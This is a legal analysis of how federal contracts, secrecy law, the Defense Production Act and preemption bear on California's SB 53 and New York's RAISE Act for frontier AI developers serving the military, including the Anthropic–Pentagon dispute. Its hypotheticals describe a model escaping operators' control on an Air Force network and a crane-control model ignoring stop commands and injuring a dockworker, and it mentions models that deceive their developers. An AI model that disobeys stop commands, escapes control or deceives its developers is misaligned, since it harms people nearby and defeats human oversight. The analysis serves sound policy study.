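Federal contracts now also contain terms on how agencies may use AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27, 2026, gives the fullest account of what happened to a supplier that objected.

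Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but already contained the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk.

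In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The two sides exchanged draft wording from December until early March. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26, and the designation followed.

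The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an April order in which the D.C. Circuit called that refusal the "impetus" for the designation under one of the two statutes. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with the company.

A supplier could once get the Pentagon to accept limits on military use, but the department now insists on its own term, and the supplier decides whether to sell. The courts disagree about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the department may choose any vendor, but that its wider measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the other statute and the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

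On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling.

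An "any lawful use" term has little effect on the state laws' disclosure duties. It governs what the customer may do with the model, so a company can accept it and still publish its framework, assess risks and report incidents. The term could conflict with the duty to follow the framework if the company has promised in the framework to bar all customers from some use. As with a contract that demands fewer refusals, section 5(d) would then suspend the promise in California, but the company would have a weak excuse in New York if it could have changed its framework first.

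According to the court record, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them, and the monitoring system could not intervene. A supplier in this position would usually learn of an incident it might have to report only if the military told it. The supplier could ask for a contract term requiring such notice, which might be easier to win than a restriction on use because it would not stop the military from doing anything.

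### Reporting an incident on a classified network

The right to redact in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), like the one in New York's RAISE Act, does not cover confidential reports to the state. Federal secrecy law largely makes up for this. Under the Espionage Act and related statutes, it can be a crime to give national defense information to someone who is not entitled to receive it, and the security rules for contractors forbid disclosing classified information without the agency's authorization. A state cannot require what federal law forbids. Both acts also provide that their duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law, so a New York court could hold that the RAISE Act does not require classified details at all.

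The states also require fairly little information about an incident. Their reporting systems must cover its date, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Companies can often provide this without describing a military operation.

Suppose a frontier model on a classified Air Force network escapes its operators' control and causes an accident that injures two technicians. One of the developer's cleared engineers helps with the repairs and learns what happened. The company could comply with both federal and state law as follows:

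1. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it tells a suitable authority within 24 hours. The FBI or the Air Force's own investigators would often qualify, and the company can use a secure channel.
2. It asks the Air Force which facts are unclassified. The company may not decide this for itself.
3. If the contract has the DFARS clause, it also asks the contracting officer to approve the release of those facts, because the clause covers unclassified information.
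4. It sends the states whatever the Air Force has cleared. This might be the date, the fact that a model escaped control and injured two people, and the fact that the developer was not using the model internally.
5. It adds to the report later if the Air Force clears more. Both acts allow amended reports.

If the Air Force classifies the date of the accident, the company leaves it out of the report. If the accident itself is secret, the company may have to send nothing, because even a blank report would reveal that something had happened. The company would be wise to keep a record of its request and the answer in case the state later asks why it did not report.

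The states' confidentiality rules do not solve this problem. California limits access to internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know," and New York has a similar rule, but neither gives anyone a federal security clearance. Some state officials do have clearances under a federal program that President Obama set up in 2010, but the company still could not brief them on classified facts unless the federal agency authorized it.

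An agency deciding what to clear would also consider who else might receive the report. California may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" national security first. New York may forward them to other government bodies and is allowed, but not required, to consider national security. The Air Force could reasonably be more cautious about a report to New York, although the copies New York forwards remain exempt from the state's public records law.

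The effect of secrecy on the published documents depends on what is secret. If the public knows that a military model exists, the company can publish a transparency report and redact the sensitive parts. If the unredacted text is classified, the company has to keep it on an approved system that state officials could not inspect without federal permission. If the model's existence is classified, any report about it would reveal that it exists, so federal law displaces the duty to publish one.

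Secrecy can also prevent a company from following its framework. For example, a company may have promised that outside evaluators will test every new model, but evaluators without security clearances cannot test a classified one. The company could use cleared evaluators, perhaps from a government laboratory, and would be excused only if the agency refused to admit any cleared evaluators.

### Whistleblowers with security clearances

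SB 53's whistleblower rules bar retaliation and contracts that stop employees from reporting, and they have no exception for classified information. An employee who reports a danger, rather than a violation of the act, must have reason to think the danger is specific and substantial.

People with clearances sign a secrecy agreement with the United States, usually Standard Form 312. The developer is not a party to it, so the agreement does not itself break SB 53's ban on gagging contracts by developers. Section 5(d), which covers agreements between a federal body and a frontier developer, does not apply either. Because the secrecy duty rests on federal law, it prevails over SB 53.

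A cleared employee therefore has to choose the recipient carefully. The standard agreement preserves the right to report violations of law to an inspector general (a federal agency's internal watchdog), and the employee can take classified concerns there through secure channels. A separate federal statute protects defense contractor employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with a contract. That wording is very close to SB 53's. The statute does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, where other rules apply.

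The employee may not send classified details to California's attorney general, but can still make a complaint that reveals no secrets, for example that the company has skipped the risk assessments its framework promises. The DFARS clause should not prevent this, because it restricts releases by the contractor, and an employee who goes to the attorney general is not acting for the company.

If an employee sends the attorney general classified material, the company may have to report the breach to the government, and the employee may lose their clearance and therefore their job. SB 53 then requires the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that only followed federal security rules should be able to prove this. If it could not, federal law would probably displace the state claim. A company that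 fires someone for the unclassified part of a complaint has no such defense.

The duty to share internal reports can also conflict with secrecy rules. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Some directors of defense suppliers have no clearance, and federal rules let a company formally exclude them from classified matters. The company would have to give those directors an unclassified summary and share the rest only with cleared colleagues.

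Federal purchasing rules support SB 53's whistleblower protections on one point. They bar agencies from contracting with companies that require employees to sign confidentiality agreements prohibiting them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so conflicts over whistleblowing do not arise under it.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

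The President, or an official acting for the President, can use the Defense Production Act to make a company accept a defense order and fill it before its other work. Under Commerce Department regulations, such an order includes a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that it is for national defense. A company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale.

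Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms of sale. The government could have answered that the company already varied its terms by customer, since its military policy was looser than its commercial one. An order to retrain a model to refuse less would have been more doubtful, because the company could have said that it did not supply such a model.

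Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, no one is liable for damages or penalties for "any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit applied this rule to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late while giving priority to military needs during the Vietnam War. The court allowed this defense even where officials had made their demands informally.

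The word "indirectly" makes the protection broad, but the missed duty still has to result from obeying the order. How far an order excuses a developer would depend on what it requires:

- An order to deliver a model by a certain date would not normally excuse a missing transparency report, since the company can do both. It might excuse a short delay if the date was so close that the same staff could not finish the report in time.
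- An order to supply a model without certain safeguards would excuse the company from a framework that promises those safeguards, but only for that model and that customer.
- An order to tell no one about the work would excuse missed reports about it. The government's power to give such an order is doubtful, because this part of the act is about whose orders come first. Section 707 would still protect a company that obeyed before a court ruled on the point.

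A general statement that AI is vital to national defense would not excuse noncompliance, because it does not require a company to do anything. Section 707 does not expire, but the power to issue priority orders does unless Congress extends it, as it has done repeatedly. A lawyer would therefore check that the power was in force when the order was made.

Section 707 protects a company only from damages and penalties. That is enough to block most enforcement of the two state laws, which rely on civil penalties. But New York's fee is neither damages nor a penalty, so the company would still owe it. A California whistleblower could also still ask a court to stop the retaliation, even if a claim for money were blocked.

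### Which duties each instrument affects

The table below applies to a large developer that has civilian customers and sells a model directly to the Pentagon. Its contract contains the DFARS clause and an "any lawful use" term. The Defense Production Act order requires delivery by a set date without usage restrictions and contains nothing about disclosure. "Partly displaced" means the duty remains for whatever the company can still lawfully do or disclose. The entries for contract terms are less certain for New York.

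| State duty | Procurement rules | Contract terms | Secrecy law, if the model's existence is public | Secrecy law, if the model's existence is classified | Defense Production Act order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and pay the fee (New York only) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Publish a framework | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Unaffected |
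| Follow the framework | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Partly displaced |
| Publish a transparency report for the model | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Displaced | Unaffected |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use of the model | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Displaced | Unaffected |
| Report the model's critical safety incidents to the state | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Displaced | Unaffected |
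| Warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of an imminent danger | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Partly displaced | Partly displaced | Unaffected |

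## Have Congress or the President displaced the state laws as a whole?

Neither Congress nor the President had displaced the state laws as a whole by early December 2026. A federal statute could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act for every developer, whoever its customers are, whereas a contract term or secrecy rule excuses a company from some duties for one piece of work. Congress has considered such a statute several times but has not passed one. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but it did not cancel any of them. Even without a federal statute, a defense supplier could argue that the Constitution bars states from regulating military AI.

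### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption is *express* when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Texas therefore could not use its consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements.

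*Field* preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states cannot regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with federal law. Nuclear safety is such a field. But in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants because the state had an economic reason, the unknown cost of disposing of the waste.

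*Conflict* preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, as in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then gave the President flexible powers over sanctions on Burma, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law undermined those powers.

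No federal statute expressly preempts SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress legislates every year on what the Pentagon buys and how, but none of that legislation sets general rules for what AI developers must publish about catastrophic risk. This weakens a supplier's potential claim that Congress occupies the field of military AI. Courts also define such fields narrowly. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant said that her employer had fired her for reporting safety violations. The Supreme Court let her sue under state law even though her complaints concerned nuclear safety.

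Rubenstein points out in *Federalism & Algorithms* that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law, and he argues that the states are free to regulate AI until Congress acts. The remaining possibility is conflict preemption, which applies to each state duty separately, through federal instruments such as procurement rules and Defense Production Act orders.

### What an executive order can do

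A President needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to make law by order. The Supreme Court established this in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) applied the principle to state law. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States violated the treaty rights of 51 Mexican nationals by not telling them they could ask their consulate for help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the convictions. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it, 6–3. The Court held that the treaties did not themselves bind state courts and that the President could not make them binding without Congress.

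An executive order issued with legal authority can displace state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Court held that an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce limited Virginia's libel law. That order covered the government's own employees, whose conduct Congress had authorized the President to regulate. No statute gives the President similar power over how private companies develop AI or what they tell a state about it.

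### The December 2025 order

The Federal Register (2025) text of Executive Order 14365 is mostly a set of instructions to federal officials:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It must include any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
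- The Commerce Department must deny some broadband money to states on the list, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
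- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Two presidential advisers must draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws.

The order does not treat defense work separately, and the only state law it singles out is Colorado's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require reporting and disclosure, so the FCC instruction directly concerns them. Neither act specifies what a developer's model should output, so the FTC instruction barely concerns them.

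However, the FCC may lack the power to adopt such a standard. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power to act. The FCC's powers cover communication by wire and radio, which does not include training a model. California has already won on a related point. The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules after deciding that it lacked authority to impose them, and internet providers argued that this decision preempted California's own rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

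The grant conditions could have more practical effect. If California agreed not to enforce SB 53 while it received a federal grant, the act would remain valid, but the state would stop pursuing penalties against both civilian and defense developers. A state could instead turn down the money or sue over the condition.

The administration has carried out the order unevenly. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, is dated January 9. But in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, complained that the Commerce Department's list was late, leaving the FCC waiting, and that the FTC was more than two months past its deadline. Meanwhile, states passed more AI laws, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

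Since then the administration has also begun to act somewhat like a regulator. In June the President signed a second order. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, it asked some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. By October, the review had become what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system, and the government had not published the framework for it.

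*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) is a serious obstacle for a developer who argues that one federal review is enough and that state reports now interfere with it. The Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officials. A company can also submit a model for federal review and still send California an incident report.

### Lawsuits since the order

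The federal government has so far intervened only in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

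According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department alleged that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it requires or permits companies to treat people differently by race, sex or religion. The department did not argue preemption. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act regulates discrimination, so a federal win on equal protection grounds would not affect them.

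The Washington Legal Foundation credits the task force with the Colorado case, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says the Justice Department's press statement did not mention the task force. The court paused enforcement of the Colorado law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The same article describes a state bill that would drop the mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027.

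The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest case is a private suit by xAI against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, explains that xAI bases its case on free speech and the loss of trade secrets, and that the same arguments could later be used against other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue.

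The task force could still sue California or New York. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a law firm's analysis, says the Commerce Department must refer a law before the task force can challenge it. But the order lets the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce Department's list, and the Justice Department joined the Colorado case when that list was already overdue. Baker Botts is right that creating the task force doesn't change anyone's duties, because only a court can block a state law.

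The order suggests two constitutional grounds on which SB 53 could be challenged. The first is that a state law regulates too much commerce outside the state. The Supreme Court weakened this theory in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which are raised outside the state. The second is that compulsory disclosure violates free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. California would answer that SB 53 asks for information about the safety of a company's own product, which is easier to defend than a demand for its views on controversial speech. Both theories would help a company that sells only to banks as much as they would help a defense supplier.

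### Attempts in Congress

The first and broadest proposal, in a version of the main 2025 tax and spending bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any regulation of AI models. A Senate committee feared that this would break the rules for budget bills, so it rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the ban would have stopped states from regulating without providing any federal oversight instead.

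That fall, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense authorization act. Several Republicans resisted, according to a news report that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling," and that a defense bill should not be used to escape state law. He cited California's new reporting rules for frontier models as an example of what preemption would undermine. Congress passed the defense act without the provision.

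In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its federal rules would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

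The draft federal rules would have been stricter than the states' laws in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable, so a theft of model weights might have counted even if nobody had used them. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which both states' laws cover.

The draft exempted state laws of general application and laws about activities "upon or after" deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could still have preempted the state laws for frontier developers. If a company trained a model solely for the Army, the draft would probably have removed the duties to produce a framework and summaries of internal risk, because both concern the period before delivery. An accident on the Army's network would happen after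 delivery, so the states could have argued that the company still had to report it to them.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful on balance. The sponsors then narrowed it, and on July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, describes it as overriding *new* state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. SB 53 was already in force, so on that description it would have survived. New York's position is less clear because Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act before the bill existed, but the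 act takes effect later.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Three major proposals were pending at the start of December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that none of them would preempt stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

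- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to this version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires federal approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, puts government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills before its session ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

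A company can obey both a strict federal law and a milder state one, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could remain in force alongside any of the three federal proposals. Conflicts could still arise, for instance if the federal regulator ordered a company to keep an evaluator's findings secret and a state required it to publish them. The next table shows how each proposal would treat defense work. "No exemption reported" means that published descriptions mention none, though the definitions in a final bill could still create one.

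| Proposal | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | National-security work |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, original version (2025) | Overrides both | Covered, since the ban applied to all state regulation of AI models |
| Ten-year moratorium, Senate committee version (2025) | Suspends them if the state takes the broadband money | Covered on the same terms |
| Defense authorization proposal (late 2025) | Probably overrides both | Unknown, because Congress never agreed on a text |
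| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Overrides most duties for three years | No exemption reported |
| Original FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Overrides new state laws only | No exemption reported |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (pending) | Leaves stronger state laws in force | No exemption reported |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Leaves stronger state laws in force | No exemption reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft (pending) | Leaves stronger state laws in force | No exemption reported |

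Even an explicit national-security exemption might not free a defense supplier from state law. Suppose Congress revived the three-year bar on state laws and added that "this Act does not apply to models developed for national defense." Because the bar is part of the act, it would not apply to those models, and the states could regulate military models but not civilian ones. If Congress instead exempted military models only from the federal duties, the bar would still cover them, and neither level of government would require disclosure. Under a bill that left state law alone, a supplier exempt from the federal duties would still have its state duties.

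### The war and foreign-affairs powers

A supplier could also argue that military AI belongs to the federal government alone, even without a statute. The Constitution lets Congress declare war and raise armies, and makes the President commander in chief. It forbids states from making treaties, and from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law because courts were using it to judge communist governments, even though no treaty or federal statute conflicted with it.

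*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the supplier's best case because it blocked a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim unpaid benefits. President Clinton had agreed with Germany on a foundation to compensate victims, and had promised to urge state governments to respect it as the only forum for such claims. Although the agreement did not forbid state disclosure laws, the Court ruled against California 5–4 because the state was threatening insurers while the President had chosen to seek their voluntary cooperation.

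So California and New York cannot win just by arguing that their acts only require information. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made much the same point for the four dissenters in *Garamendi*. The states need to show that the cases differ in substance, and they probably can. The insurance law conflicted with signed agreements with foreign governments, while the United States has published no agreement on what AI developers must disclose. An unpublished review framework is a poor substitute, since a court would need to know what the federal policy is before it could find a conflict. In *Medellín*, the Court also described the President's power to settle claims by executive agreement as narrow and based on long practice.

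Unlike *Garamendi*, the Ninth Circuit does not always require a conflict with federal policy. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that extended the time for insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide, because the law's real purpose lay outside the states' traditional responsibilities and the law intruded on foreign affairs. SB 53 differs because it aims to protect residents from deadly accidents and attacks, which is one of a state's oldest responsibilities, and it takes no position on any foreign government's conduct. A supplier might still make the same argument against SB 53, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons and cyberattacks.

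The war powers give the supplier a more direct argument. In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and Army reservist whose lungs were damaged by smoke from burn pits in Iraq, sued under a federal statute that protects returning service members. He said Texas had refused him a job he could still do. Texas claimed immunity, but the Supreme Court ruled for Torres, 5–4, reasoning that the states had agreed when they joined the Union that their sovereignty would yield to federal policy on building and keeping a military.

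*Torres* did not hold that state laws give way whenever they affect the armed forces, though the supplier could argue that it means state AI laws must yield too. Torres had a statute to rely on, and the Court was deciding whether Congress could authorize his suit against a state. A broader rule would be hard to reconcile with the Court's decision to let Pennsylvania set the price of milk for an Army camp. Under *Torres*, Congress clearly could exempt military AI from state law, and its silence weakens the supplier's argument.

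California and New York can also say that their acts set no military or foreign policy, since developers' duties are the same whoever the customer is and the Pentagon remains free to buy and use any model. This argument seems strong enough to defeat a challenge to either law as a whole. But if the President agreed with an ally to keep certain AI incidents confidential, *Garamendi* would give a developer a good argument for withholding those incidents from the states, though its other duties would continue.

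## How would enforcement and a contractor's defenses work in court?

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco supplies the Army with a modified version of its model, and the Army uses it to direct cranes at a commercial port in California. The model keeps a crane moving after its operators command it to stop, and the crane breaks a dockworker's leg. One of the developer's engineers helps with the repairs, so the company knows what happened. Under SB 53, the company has 15 days to tell the state, because a loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident. It doesn't report the accident, and a year later the attorney general hears about it from the dockworker's lawyer and sues.

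### Who may sue

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for the missing report. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. So if the company had fired the engineer for urging it to report, the engineer could sue. The dockworker cannot sue over the report but can bring an ordinary negligence claim for the injury.

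For a breach like this one, SB 53 provides only a civil penalty. The attorney general could also seek a court order by adding a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice, though the company might argue that the legislature meant SB 53's penalty to be the only remedy. New York's attorney general could bring a similar claim under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business.

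### Getting the facts

The state has to prove that the developer and model exceed the thresholds, that the model escaped control and injured someone, and that the company knew. The state can use its own files to show that it received no report. The dockworker and others at the port can describe the accident, but the company and the Army hold most of the evidence of why the crane kept moving.

California's attorney general can subpoena a company before suing it. If the company refuses, the state must ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

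Evidence from the Army is harder to get. In *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI official for obeying a Justice Department order to withhold records. Federal agencies now have regulations on when their staff may testify or hand over documents, and a state court cannot override a refusal. The state would have to challenge the refusal in a separate federal case, where the judge would normally consider only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily.

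### Moving the case to federal court

The developer would probably prefer a federal judge. A federal defense is not normally enough to get one, because jurisdiction depends on the plaintiff's claim, and this claim rests on California law. The main exception is the federal officer removal statute. It descends from an 1833 law that protected customs officials whom South Carolina was prosecuting, and it now also covers some private parties who help federal officers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026) lists three requirements:

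- The defendant is a federal body or officer, or was "acting under" one.
- The suit is "for or relating to" an act under color of federal office.
- The defendant has a colorable federal defense, meaning a plausible one, even if it may lose.

In that case, a Louisiana parish sued oil companies under a 1978 coastal protection law and challenged how Chevron's predecessor had drilled for oil during the Second World War. The predecessor had a wartime contract to refine aviation gasoline for the military. The contract did not specify how the company should obtain crude oil, so the lower courts sent the case back to state court.

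All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a defendant does not have to show that its federal duties required or caused the conduct it is being sued over. The connection only has to be closer than "tenuous, remote, or peripheral." His example of a remote connection was a suit over an oil company's climate change advertising, which did not relate to fuel it had produced for the government decades earlier. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but would have required a causal link.

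The *Plaquemines* ruling helps the developer in the crane case. California would argue that it is suing over a form that the developer's San Francisco office never sent, not over the developer's work for the Army. The developer could answer that the accident happened during that work and that its Army contract governs what it may disclose. The developer would probably win this point.

The contractor would also have to show that it was acting under a federal officer, a point the parties in *Plaquemines* did not dispute. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that merely complying with federal regulation is not enough, but it distinguished contractors that help the government produce something it needs. A developer that adapts a model to the Army's requirements is giving that kind of help. One that sold the Army its ordinary public model would have a weaker claim, because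 the Army would be just another customer.

The last requirement is easy to meet if the contract restricts the release of information, but it still excludes some cases. In *Mesa v. California* (1989), two mail carriers could not move their prosecutions for driving offenses to federal court because they had no federal defense.

A federal judge would still apply SB 53, but removal can cause long delays because the parties can immediately appeal an order returning this kind of case to state court. The Louisiana parishes sued in 2013 and were still litigating over the right court in 2026. According to Jackson's opinion, Congress amended the removal statute in 2011 to cover proceedings in which someone seeks a court-ordered subpoena, so the developer could also try to move a dispute over the state's investigation to federal court.

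Removal to federal court could also hurt the developer by making it easier for California to get the Army's records. In *Exxon Shipping v. Department of the Interior* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that the ordinary rules for gathering evidence in federal lawsuits apply to federal agencies even if they are not parties.

### Yearsley, Boyle and Hencely

The oldest contractor defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorized. A contractor that exceeds its authority does not have this protection.

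In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, Justice Kagan (2026) refused to treat the *Yearsley* defense as an immunity from suit. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quotes the Court as saying that *Yearsley* "will never shield unlawful conduct." A developer that loses on *Yearsley* before trial will normally have to hand over evidence and go through the trial before it can appeal that ruling. It can, however, get a quick appeal on which court should hear the case.

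*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned military equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that state law on design defects gives way if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
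3. the supplier warned the United States of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defense would not normally apply to a stock product or to a feature that the specifications left open. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. A state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can provide both that feature and the specified capacity.

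In the crane case, *Boyle* could defeat the dockworker's negligence claim if the Army had specified that the model must keep working until two officers confirmed a stop command, and the developer had built it that way and warned the Army of the risk. If the Army had only ordered software to run cranes, *Boyle* would not block the claim, as with the air conditioner.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) shows what happens when a contractor departs from its instructions. Fluor was responsible for supervising an Afghan employee at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan who turned out to be working for the Taliban. In 2016, the employee killed five people with a bomb he had built on the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, survived with severe injuries and sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. An Army investigation had found that Fluor's poor supervision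 was the main cause of the attack.

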